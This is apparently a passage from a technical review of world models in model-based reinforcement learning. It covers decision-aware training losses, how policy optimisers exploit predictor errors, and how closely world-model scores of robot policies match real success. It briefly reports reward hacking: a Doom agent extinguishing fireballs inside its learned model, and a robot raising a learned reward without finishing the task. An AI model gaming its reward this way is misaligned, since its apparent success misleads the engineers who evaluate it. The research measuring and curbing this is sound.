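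In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed adding to the likelihood a bonus that increases with the highest long-run reward achievable in the model. Any forecast for the new road fits the driver's records equally well, so the bonus lowers the forecast, perhaps to 25 minutes. The driver then tries the road, and experience corrects the forecast to 20. If the road had taken 50 minutes, the driver would have lost 20 minutes on that one trip.

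Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, apply this idea to a trained world model that meets unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred images or objects in new colours. Their loss is

Loss = prediction error on recent transitions + α × predicted distance from the goal

At each step, the planner searches over action sequences and keeps its last 200 candidates. The agent carries out the first action of the best one and stores the outcome along with the previous four. A single training step then adjusts the model to predict those five outcomes better and to bring the 200 predicted rollouts closer to the goal. The weight α rises over the task, so optimism is weakest at the start, when the agent has the least data about the new conditions. After the task, the model returns to its original parameters.

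For LeWorldModel with seven kinds of image corruption, the success rates were:

| Task | No adaptation | Prediction error only | With the optimistic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

Adapting to prediction error alone raised success by an average of 6.9 points across eight such settings and three world models, and adding the optimistic term brought the gain to 13.5 points. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the term on two tasks, success fell below the level reached with prediction error alone, so the direction of the bias matters. The better agents did not consistently have lower prediction error on their own transitions.

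The method clearly fails on TwoRoom. Its optimistic term relies on distances between embeddings, which Singh found to be misleading there. This cannot be the whole explanation, because adapting to prediction error alone also made things worse. The method adds only about 20 milliseconds per step for two of the world models. For the third, which has much larger embeddings, it raised the time per step from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds.

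Optimism works here because the agent's next real step shows when a prediction was too optimistic. An agent that learns from fixed recordings can't check its predictions this way, so many methods for that setting make the model pessimistic instead.

### Wrong values, new tasks and random outcomes

Decision-aware losses are hard to use at the start of training because the agent needs a good value function to train the model and a good model to learn the value function. VaGraM reduces this problem by using the value function only at recorded states. An auxiliary prediction loss also gives the model a reliable training signal while the value function is still poor.

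For goal-reaching tasks, the training target can be computed directly from recorded runs, without a learned value. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) takes a recorded run and treats a later state in it as the goal. If the goal is d steps away and each step before it gives a reward of −1, the discounted return is −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a goal 50 steps away gives −39.5. However, this target measures how long the recorded behaviour took to reach the goal, which may be much longer than necessary.

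Another objection is that a value-aware model discards information that a later task may need. Choi and Zhang raise this in *Iterative Value-Aware Modeling Learning*, their class slides on Farahmand's paper, where they ask what purpose such a model serves if it can't be reused. The heater model shows the problem, as does Wang and colleagues' grid world, where the second task depended on a colour that was irrelevant to the first.

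Training on many tasks from the start can help a model transfer to new ones. Hu and Xu's model learns values for many possible goals, so it has to keep the information that distinguishes them. TD-MPC2, an agent that combines value, reward and embedding prediction, learned 80 control tasks with one model. Wei and colleagues report that this pretraining nearly doubled its performance when its developers fine-tuned it on new tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their optimistic model of a small grid sped up learning on similar tasks and did not slow it on dissimilar ones, but a grid that small is weak evidence for larger problems. Even with many training tasks, a model may still discard information that none of them required.

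The third objection is mathematical. Voelcker and colleagues proved that common value-aware losses can favour the wrong model when the model's predictions are random. Imagine a lift that goes to a floor worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a floor worth 0 otherwise, so that its expected value is 6. A model sends the lift to the better floor with probability q. Training draws one floor from the model, compares its value with that of one recorded arrival, and squares the difference. The result is 100 if the floors differ and 0 if they match, which averages to

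100 × [0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q] = 60 − 20q

The true model, with q = 0.6, has a loss of 48, but the loss is lowest at q = 1, where it is 40. There the model always predicts the better floor and overstates the lift's value by 4. The sampled loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so training makes the model less random than it should be.

The agent can solve this part of the problem by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the variance is 100q(1 − q), and the corrected loss is lowest at q = 0.6.

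MuZero trains the value function on the same loss as the model, which causes a separate error that the correction does not remove. Even with a perfect model, the sampled floor is independent of the recorded one, so training pulls the values of both floors towards 6. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on the corrected loss and the value function on an ordinary loss that compares each state with what followed that same state.

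In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the correction reliably gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. It clearly improved a MuZero-style loss with a random model on simulated humanoid robots, but made less difference on simulated dogs.

Many agents avoid the problem because their models are deterministic. A deterministic model of the lift can work even though no floor is worth 6, because it only has to output an embedding to which the value function assigns 6. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under mild continuity conditions, a flexible enough model can always do this for one-step predictions. The auxiliary loss can interfere by pulling the prediction towards the average of the two floors' embeddings, whose value is 6 only if the value function is linear in the embedding.

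### What current agents train on

Despite about a decade of work on decision-aware losses, most prominent world models of 2025 and 2026 still learn mainly by prediction:

| System | What its world model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | video frames, and later also rewards and recorded actions |
| V-JEPA 2, PLDM and LeWorldModel | the next embedding |
| JEDI | the next embedding, by removing noise |
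| TD-MPC2 | the next embedding, the reward and the value |
| VPFlow | the value only |

V-JEPA 2, PLDM and LeWorldModel learn from recordings that contain no rewards and plan towards a goal image, so they have no value function to train on. *JEDI* (2026) describes an agent for Atari games. DRILL, the robot world model, is another exception to the general practice because it learns to raise the return of the policy it trains.

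The strongest evidence for a purely decision-aware loss comes from VPFlow. Hu and Xu trained the same system with either its value loss or a loss on the next embedding. The embedding loss cut the embedding error by between one and eight orders of magnitude but did not improve the success rate on any of four datasets. The success rate fell from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on one dataset and from 79.2 per cent to zero on another.

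That comparison puts prediction at a disadvantage, because Hu and Xu's version lacked the term that LeWorldModel and similar systems use to prevent embeddings from collapsing. On the last dataset, its encoder learned embeddings so uninformative that predicting them was trivial. Hu and Xu also compared VPFlow with LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2. Those three systems all scored zero on 12 of 13 image datasets, but they use a different planner. Across 30 datasets, VPFlow succeeded in 52.1 per cent of trials with its own planner and in 10.0 per cent with one that searched directly over actions, so the planner accounts for much of its advantage.

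Other ablations favour keeping a prediction loss. In *PAVE* (2026), a robot policy learned from a network that estimates the value of each state. Also training that network to predict future embeddings improved the policy, with everything else unchanged. Voelcker and colleagues found that their value-aware loss was stable on its own but needed the auxiliary prediction loss to achieve more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. On five Atari games, *JEDI* did best when the encoder and the predictor learned together, and worst when the encoder learned separately to reconstruct images. This shows that the kind of prediction matters, but the ablation did not include a value-aware version.

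Together, these results favour combining the two kinds of loss over using either alone. It is less certain how much the decision-aware loss contributes because, as Wang and colleagues point out, research on these losses has not compared models with the same total error. Such a comparison would show whether the gains come from better accuracy where it matters for decisions or from better accuracy overall.

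Several new methods take an intermediate approach that needs no value function: they train the model specifically to predict how the outcome depends on the action. They do this because a planner only compares actions. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) shows that a model's total error can fall while its error in the differences between actions grows.

### Which objective to use

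For a fixed task with a known reward, TD-MPC2's combination of value, reward and embedding prediction is a sensible default. The decision-aware terms should help most when the model is small or the observations contain much irrelevant detail, because VaGraM and Optimal Model Design beat likelihood training in those cases. If the model is stochastic, the value loss needs the variance correction. For a one-shot choice among known options, the substitute for regret is simpler and more direct.

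A model that will serve many tasks should learn mainly by prediction, unless the engineer can list the tasks in advance. If the tasks all consist of reaching some state, training on values for many goals is a reasonable alternative. When a deployed model encounters new conditions, the engineer can use the optimistic loss to adapt it to the current task and then discard the changes.

With little data, the choice of objective depends on whether the agent can collect more. If it can, optimism about untried actions leads it to informative data. Otherwise, likelihood weighted towards the current policy is safer, because a value function learned from a few recordings is an unreliable basis for deciding what the model should ignore. Lambert and colleagues' weights also worked best on small datasets, so they are worth trying when a good demonstration is available.

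A model meant only for evaluation should be trained to maximize likelihood, with extra weight on data similar to what the policies it will score would generate. The optimistic objectives are unsuitable because they bias the model towards predicting success. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the ordinary reward, measured in their optimistic model, overstates the real return. A model trained with a loss based on one policy's value function may leave out the details that make another policy fail.

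## Measuring how far an optimiser exploits the predictor

A model may overstate a policy's return because its training objective is optimistic. A model trained only for accuracy can also overstate it, once a planner or a training run has searched for behaviour that scores well in the model.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 10 equally good plans, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's score is right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error because the plans are equally good. The largest of 10 such errors averages about 1.5. With 100 plans, that average rises to about 2.5 because the planner has more errors to choose from, even though the model is just as accurate.

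Plans usually differ in quality, so a search also brings real gains. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 as well, then on average half of the best plan's lead in score is real and half is error:

| Plans compared | Overrating if all are equally good | Real gain if quality varies | Overrating if quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
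| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In this example, a wider search always finds a better plan, although it overstates the improvement. When the model's errors are rare but large, a wider search can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one plan in 1,000 takes the robot through a wall in the model and scores 20, but is actually no better than average. These plans add only 0.02 to the model's average error. A search over 100 random plans finds one about 10 per cent of the time. A search over 5,000 finds one 99 per cent of the time, so it nearly always returns a plan that is no better than average.

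Real planners do not draw plans independently, and similar plans share errors, which reduces the effect. But many planners repeatedly refine their best candidates, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy over many updates, so both can reach behaviour that the predictor overrates and that random sampling would hardly ever find.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported training an agent entirely inside a world model of the shooting game Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent won the modelled game by extinguishing incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

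### Exploitability gap and policy lift

Yu and colleagues define two measures for a policy π̂ that an optimiser has produced using a model:

Exploitability gap = J_model(π̂) − J_real(π̂)

Policy lift = J_real(π̂) − J_real(π_base)

J is the expected return, and π_base is a baseline, usually the policy before optimisation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 per cent of real trials before training. After training inside a world model, it succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated trials and 65 per cent of real ones. The gap between simulated and real success after training is 25 percentage points, and the lift in real success over the baseline is 15. The training was worthwhile, but an engineer who relied on the simulated success rate would have greatly overestimated the robot's real performance.

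Neither the gap nor the lift is enough alone. A policy that never moves may have a gap of zero, because the model correctly predicts that it will fail. If both are large, the model is useful for training policies but not for estimating how good they have become.

The gap also includes any bias the model had before optimisation. The Gemini Robotics Team's video simulator, for example, gave success rates that were too low. Suppose a model predicts 40 per cent for a starting policy that really succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent for a trained policy that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The final gap is 10 points, but the model has gone from underestimating success by 10 points to overestimating it by 10, a change of 20 points during training. Engineers should therefore also measure the starting policy, both in the model and in the real environment.

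### Measuring the gap at rising optimisation strength

A full test, which builds on the protocol that Yu and colleagues recommend, has five steps:

1. Fix the optimiser, the data and the computing budget, and measure the starting policy in the model and in reality.
2. Optimise against the model and save copies of the policy along the way. For a planner, raise the number of candidate plans instead.
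3. Estimate each copy's predicted return from fresh rollouts in the model.
4. Run the same copies in reality, or in a trusted simulator, from the same starting situations.
5. Plot both returns against the amount of optimisation.

New rollouts are necessary if the model's predictions are stochastic, because a policy may have looked best during training due to a few lucky rollouts. Evaluating the policy on new rollouts removes the effect of that luck, but the model's own errors still affect the result.

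Repeating the measurement during optimisation shows when to stop. If the predicted and real returns are both rising, further optimisation is still useful. If the predicted return keeps rising while the real return levels off or falls, the optimiser is mostly exploiting the predictor's errors, and the engineer should go back to the saved copy of the agent with the best real return.

The number of real trials limits how precisely the gap can be measured. With 20 trials, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 points, so a gap of 15 points could be due to chance. With 100 trials, the standard error is 5 points. Where even that many trials are impractical, Yu and colleagues suggest at least running the plans that the model scores highest and reporting whether they succeed. For simulators, they propose a harsher test in which evaluators search, within safety limits, for the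 action sequences with the highest predicted value and run a safe subset of them.

### What researchers have measured so far

Yu and colleagues checked roughly forty papers on world models for training or evaluating policies, and found that essentially none reported this measurement. About a dozen tested whether a model ranked fixed policies correctly. Many reported only the error on recorded data and the final success of the trained policy, from which readers cannot tell how much success the model had predicted. The count covers the metrics that Yu and colleagues recorded in their tables; they did not audit every appendix.

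One of the forty, *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reports a closely related measurement. They trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video world model, tested them in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of robot-arm tasks, and plotted success in both during training. Success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The two curves agreed better after they retrained the world model on runs of the improved policy. They give no figure for the gap. Some runs in the world model also started partway through a task, so the two success rates may not be strictly comparable, but the divergence still suggests that the policy was exploiting the world model.

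Training inside world models still raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent, using 2,500 LIBERO runs for each group of tasks. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same number of runs, reached only 44.6 per cent. On two real robot arms, training inside world models raised success from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also reports how much training in world models raised success, but not how far the models overstated it. Policies trained in a world model that had no data from the target tasks succeeded in 52.3 per cent of trials, and those trained after the model had learned from 500 runs of these tasks succeeded in 66.0 per cent. Direct reinforcement learning reached 47.9 per cent with about 500 runs and 58.8 per cent with about 2,500. Better prediction clearly helped on one group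 of tasks, where the world model with the worst video quality raised success by 0.8 points and the one with the best raised it by 33.4.

Some optimisers exploit their model very little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, using three training seeds and ten test runs per seed. The differences were small, probably because the planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every real step.

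Even with an accurate world model, training can fail if a second predictor supplies the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model judged whether a robot had fitted a nut. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. Language models trained against a reward model can show the same pattern.

### How much error a planner can tolerate

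*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost always possible. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to their real returns. When policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or, in a degenerate case, every policy earns the same return. Considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

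For example, suppose a robot chooses how fast to take a corner. It skids above 1.5 metres per second, but the model predicts skidding only above 2. Between these speeds, going faster raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the model ranks any two speeds in this range in the wrong order. Avoiding this would require every small policy change that raises the predicted return to also raise the real one.

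The theorem doesn't say how costly the wrong order is. For that, the paper asks when reality can prefer one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of the next state, such a disagreement is impossible when

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is the effective horizon. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, it can be up to about 10 steps. Planning over 100 steps with the same tolerance requires δ = 0.0001. These are worst-case guarantees for problems with finitely many states and actions, so many planners will do better, but they show why shortening the horizon is an effective precaution.

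### Penalising uncertain predictions

As another precaution, engineers can find where the model is likely to be wrong by training an ensemble, which is several copies of the model with different random starting points. The copies usually agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are sparse. If five copies predict that a robot's next position will be between 1.9 and 2.1, the prediction is probably safe to use, but if their predictions range from −1 to 8, a planner should not rely on them.

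MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, used such warnings for agents that learn from fixed recordings. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut has a predicted reward of 20 and an uncertainty of 9, while the usual road has a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 0, the agent takes the shortcut. With λ = 1, both options are worth 11 after the penalty, and with any larger λ the agent takes the road. If the predicted rewards are accurate, taking the road gives up 8 units of reward.

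Pessimism causes that loss, which *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes as a sacrifice of exploration and generalisation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the trade-off in a recent robot model. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated return but also lowered the reward the policy earned in the model. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the policy is better, and the engineer should choose λ by the real return.

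Disagreement within an ensemble can reflect real randomness as well as gaps in what the models have learned, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out. Penalising disagreement may therefore discourage a gamble even when the models predict its odds accurately. Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction. In Joseph and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, no member of the model class could represent the wind, so disagreement within an ensemble from that class would probably not have revealed the error.

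Training five copies also takes about five times as much compute as training one, which is a serious obstacle for large video models such as Jiang and colleagues', which builds on a video generator with about five billion parameters. Some newer methods therefore use a separate check on the generated video. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that detects hallucinated frames and adjusts the reward accordingly. This takes less compute than an ensemble, but a policy might exploit the detector too, since it is also a learned predictor.

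### Abstaining when uncertain

A stricter option is to avoid using uncertain predictions. MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty when it reaches a region where the model is too uncertain. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a rollout when it leaves the region that the data support, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) uses the model only where uncertainty is below a threshold.

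Abstention stops a planner from exploiting the predictor's errors where it is known to be unreliable, but it also leaves the agent without predictions in unfamiliar situations, where a better policy may lie. Lowering the uncertainty threshold rejects more bad predictions but also more good ones. Yu and colleagues recommend checking whether errors in predicted return fall as the threshold is lowered. If they don't, the uncertainty measure isn't useful for deciding when to abstain.

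### Starting from real states and stopping early

Short rollouts limit how far a policy can get from the data. MBPO, a 2019 method, starts many rollouts from recorded states and runs each for only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. But such short rollouts show only the immediate consequences of the agent's actions. A value function has to estimate the return after that, and its estimate can also be wrong.

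Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to video world models, starting some imagined runs from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail. Without these starts, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5 to 79.7 per cent.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer task, in which a robot packs a phone in four stages over about 700 control steps. When the world model generated the whole task from the first frame, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Starting each stage from recorded frames brought its estimates closer to the real rates. Both sets of predictions used the same recorded trajectories, so the overestimate came from the length of the rollouts, not from optimisation. A policy trained on such rollouts would still have learned from false successes.

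They then trained policies in several ways and ran each one 20 times on the real robot:

| Training in the world model | Packed the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Whole task, reward for each stage | 55% |
| Separate stages, practised as often as the policy normally reached them | 20% |
| Separate stages, practised equally often | 75% |

Short rollouts were clearly not sufficient, since one of the two policies trained on separate stages did worse than the policy with no extra training. This weaker policy had little practice at the last stage and completed it in only 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 for the policy that practised every stage equally. The difference between 55 and 75 per cent (11 successes against 15) could easily be chance. Training on separate stages was faster, at 28 minutes per update instead of 121, but people had to mark the boundaries between stages and the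 team had to train a success detector for each stage.

### Refreshing the model with the new policy's data

The most direct remedy is to run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the model on the resulting data. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the model, that data will include the true outcomes of the actions that exploit it. The agent in Lambert and colleagues' basic method does this routinely, as did the control engineers who alternated between modelling and redesign.

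Jiang and colleagues tested whether the new policy's data matter more than the amount of data. They trained policies in three versions of their world model and measured success on two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Data for the world model | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

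A thousand more runs of the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand runs of the new policy added 6.7. Collecting the new runs requires using a half-trained policy on the real system, which may be slow or dangerous. The refreshed model will also have its own errors, which further training can exploit.

Several recent systems repeat the cycle. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds each updated policy's runs back to the world model. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) retrains the world model on both successes and failures. It also screens imagined runs for task progress and consistency with the robot's actions before a policy learns from them.

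When new trials are impossible, people might correct the model by judging its predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing them two predicted runs and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which is better at the task would be a mistake, because people might prefer a run that reaches the goal by passing through a wall. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent when the method concentrated on uncertain regions, and to 93.2 per cent when it did not.

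The method is still far from practical for training a model from scratch. Even with a program giving error-free answers in place of people, it needed about a million comparisons to match what the model could learn from 1,000 real transitions. The maze tests measured prediction error and uncertainty, so they don't show how much the gap shrank for a policy trained in the repaired model.

### Scores for policies that the model helped to produce

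Because of the selection effect, validating a score on fixed policies does not validate it for policies selected or trained using that score. For example, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between success in their world model and success on the real robot, across six combinations of task and policy. This is good evidence about similar policies, but they made the comparison before any reinforcement learning in the model, and that training can lead a policy to behaviour that none of the six showed.

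Selecting the policy with the highest estimated success can exploit the model's errors even without training. If ten existing policies are equally good and the model's estimates of their success have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the policy with the highest estimate will look nearly 8 points better than it is, on average. The model may still be useful for choosing a policy, but the engineer needs real trials of the chosen policy to know how good it is.

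Those trials must be separate from the ones used to choose the policy. Suppose an engineer runs ten policies 20 times each on the real robot, and each has a true success rate of 50 per cent. On average, the best-scoring policy will succeed in about 67 per cent of its original trials but only about 50 per cent of new ones.

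## Running policies inside a learned world model to score them

Real trials are the most direct way to score a policy, but they are laborious. Evaluating OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, took about 2,500 real rollouts and about 100 hours of human labor. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, watch the arm and record the outcome, and each new version of the policy needs a new set of trials. A world model needs no physical reset, and many copies of it can run at once. Robot laboratories therefore want to run policies inside a world model and use the share of simulated successes as the score. In published tests, the agreement between these scores and the reference success rates has ranged from almost exact to very weak.

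### From a starting frame to a success rate

The standard procedure is a closed loop, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran with seven world models:

1. Take the first camera image and the robot's state from a reference trial, and give the policy the same instruction.
2. Let the policy choose its next actions, often several steps at a time.
3. Have the world model generate the images that those actions would produce.
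4. Return the last image to the policy as its next observation, together with an updated robot state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a time limit.
6. Judge from the video whether the robot completed the task.
7. Do this from many starting situations, and compare the success rate with the one in the reference trials.

A world model's policy scores can be checked against results from a real robot or a conventional simulator. A simulator can run thousands of trials and provides the position of every object, but scores that match its results may still differ from those on a real robot.

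Zhang and colleagues stopped each run at 1.2 times the length of the matching reference run, which could bias the score if it cut off slow successes. When they extended 3,500 of the failed runs that had reached this limit, only 17 went on to succeed.

A person, a vision-language model or a small classifier can judge whether a run succeeded. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to check every generated frame and counted a run as a success if the task looked complete in any frame, so one misleading frame could cause a failed run to be counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues used two vision-language models, which agreed on 90.1 per cent of videos, and an expert settled the rest. On a sample of videos from the conventional simulators, the video labels matched the simulators' own records 99.8 per cent of the time, but generated videos are probably harder to judge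 because they can be blurred or distorted.

Mistakes by the judge tend to shrink the differences between policies' scores. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of failed runs and rejects 5 per cent of successful ones. A policy with a true success rate of 20 per cent then scores 27 per cent, and one with a true rate of 80 per cent scores 78 per cent. The ranking is still correct, but the difference has fallen from 60 points to 51.

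Some researchers replay recorded actions in the world model instead of running the policy in it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its world model, HF-WM, the first image of a real trial and the actions the policy took in that trial, and GPT-5 judges the resulting video. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with action sequences from a conventional simulator and human judges.

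Replaying recorded actions in a world model is an easier test than running the policy in a closed loop. The policy never acts on a generated image, so flaws in the image cannot change its next action. The recorded actions can also reveal the outcome, since an arm that has missed a cup may reach for it again. Replay needs actions recorded in a reference trial, so it can help validate a world model but cannot replace the trial.

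### Measures of agreement

Suppose there are K policies, where policy i has a real success rate sᵢ and a predicted one ŝᵢ. Pearson's correlation between the two sets of rates is:

r = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(ŝᵢ − m̂) / √[Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − m̂)²]

Here s̄ is the average real rate and m̂ the average predicted rate. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of policies that the world model puts in the right order.

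None of these measures takes account of how much a ranking mistake would cost. Swapping two policies that succeed 50 and 51 per cent of the time hardly matters, while swapping two at 20 and 80 per cent could ruin a project. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that evaluated real-world robot policies in a conventional simulator. Tu and colleagues give the formula used in SIMPLER's code:

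vᵢⱼ = |sᵢ − sⱼ| if the real and predicted rates disagree on whether i beats j, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real success between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these differences over all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0.

The table compares three hypothetical world models that score the same three policies. MMRV and the mean gap are in percentage points. The mean gap is the average absolute difference between predicted and real rates.

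| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in order | MMRV | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 40% | 50% | 80% | | | | | |
| Model 1 | 20% | 30% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Model 2 | 52% | 48% | 80% | 0.94 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Model 3 | 40% | 70% | 65% | 0.57 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 20.0 | 11.7 |

Model 1 gets a perfect score on every ranking measure but has the largest mean gap, because it scores every policy 20 points too low. Models 2 and 3 have the same Spearman correlation and pairwise accuracy. But Model 2 swaps policies A and B, which are 10 points apart, while Model 3 swaps B and C, which are 30 points apart and include the best policy. Of the ranking measures, only MMRV shows that Model 3's mistake is worse.

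MMRV also depends on how it treats ties. HF-WM predicted equal success for two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90 trials. The formula counts this as a violation for the better policy but not for the worse one, which gives (1/90)/6 ≈ 0.002. Counting it for both would double the figure. MMRV values from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat ties the same way.

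### How closely the scores have matched

The strongest closed-loop result comes from PrimeSim, a video world model trained on about 30,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Davies and colleagues ran eight versions of one robot policy from the same 300 starting situations in PrimeSim and in the LIBERO simulator, where success rates ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7.0. It was close even for a policy trained inside it, predicting 71.9 per cent success where LIBERO measured 73.2. These results do not show how well PrimeSim would predict success on a real robot.

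HF-WM and PlayWorld have both been tested against real robots. Tu and colleagues compared HF-WM's predictions with 90 real runs for each of six policies. The differences between the predicted and real number of successes for each policy added up to only 13 over all 540 runs. HF-WM may have predicted more than 13 individual runs incorrectly, because a falsely predicted success and a missed one cancel out in a policy's total.

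In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) used the harder closed-loop test. They built 18 policies of varying quality for tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, and ran each one 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the world model. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.877.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, found weaker agreement. They followed the protocol of WorldGym, an earlier world model for policy evaluation. They ran three policies on 17 tasks in five world models of their own and used a vision-language model to judge success. Across policies and tasks, the correlations with real success rates were between 0.49 and 0.62.

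| Study | Policies | Reference | Actions | Correlation | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | simulator | live | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | real robots | replayed | 0.983 | 2.4 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | real robot | live | 0.877 | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 4, in 6 settings | simulator | replayed | 0.937 (Spearman) | 7.1 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | 3, on 17 tasks | real robots | live | 0.49 to 0.62 | not reported |
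| Zhang and colleagues | 5, on each of 20 tasks | simulator | live | −0.31 to 0.60 | not reported |

The correlations in this table can't be used to rank the world models, because the tests differ in difficulty. HF-WM's test was easier because it used replayed actions, and PrimeSim's was easier because the policies it scored were far apart in quality. Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task and averaged the results, which is a stricter test than pooling all the tasks.

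### Invented successes

World models often show the robot succeeding when it should have failed. In DreamTrue's test, the baseline model sometimes predicted a completed task after a missed grasp. A straight line fitted to the baseline's results gives 8.7 per cent success for a policy that never succeeds, so the baseline inflated the weakest policies' scores most. Its average error was 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DreamTrue. Each success rate came from only ten action sequences, so these errors amount to miscounting 31 and 17 successes out of 240 sequences.

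Yin and colleagues also found that "hallucinated success" was the most common fault in their baseline world models. A likely cause is that the training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In these, an object nearly always rises when a gripper closes around it and lifts, so a model can learn to show the object rising even when the gripper has missed it.

One remedy is to collect more failures. PlayWorld's data came from a robot that played with objects for 30 hours, largely unsupervised. One model proposed tasks such as pushing or stacking an object, and a policy attempted them, with many missed grasps, slips and collisions. However, diversity alone did not help. A world model trained on data from people freely playing with objects through a remotely controlled robot gave the worst scores of all, which Yin and colleagues attribute to a poor match between that data and how policies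 behave.

DreamTrue corrects the world model without new robot data. Li and colleagues altered recorded actions so that some grasps would miss, generated videos of the results, and trained the world model to avoid physical faults, using a second model trained on human labels to detect them. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 per cent. Accuracy on recorded actions hardly changed, so image error on the recordings would not have revealed the improvement.

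### Underrated policies and cheap sampling

A world model can also be too pessimistic. Davies and colleagues compared PrimeSim with a publicly available video model that someone had tuned on LIBERO. Its correlation with the simulator was 0.91, but it underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points:

| Success in the simulator | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
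| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy got the lowest prediction of the three. As with the NAVSIM scores for driving, the high overall correlation comes mostly from separating strong policies from weak ones, but a team choosing a policy to release usually has to compare strong ones.

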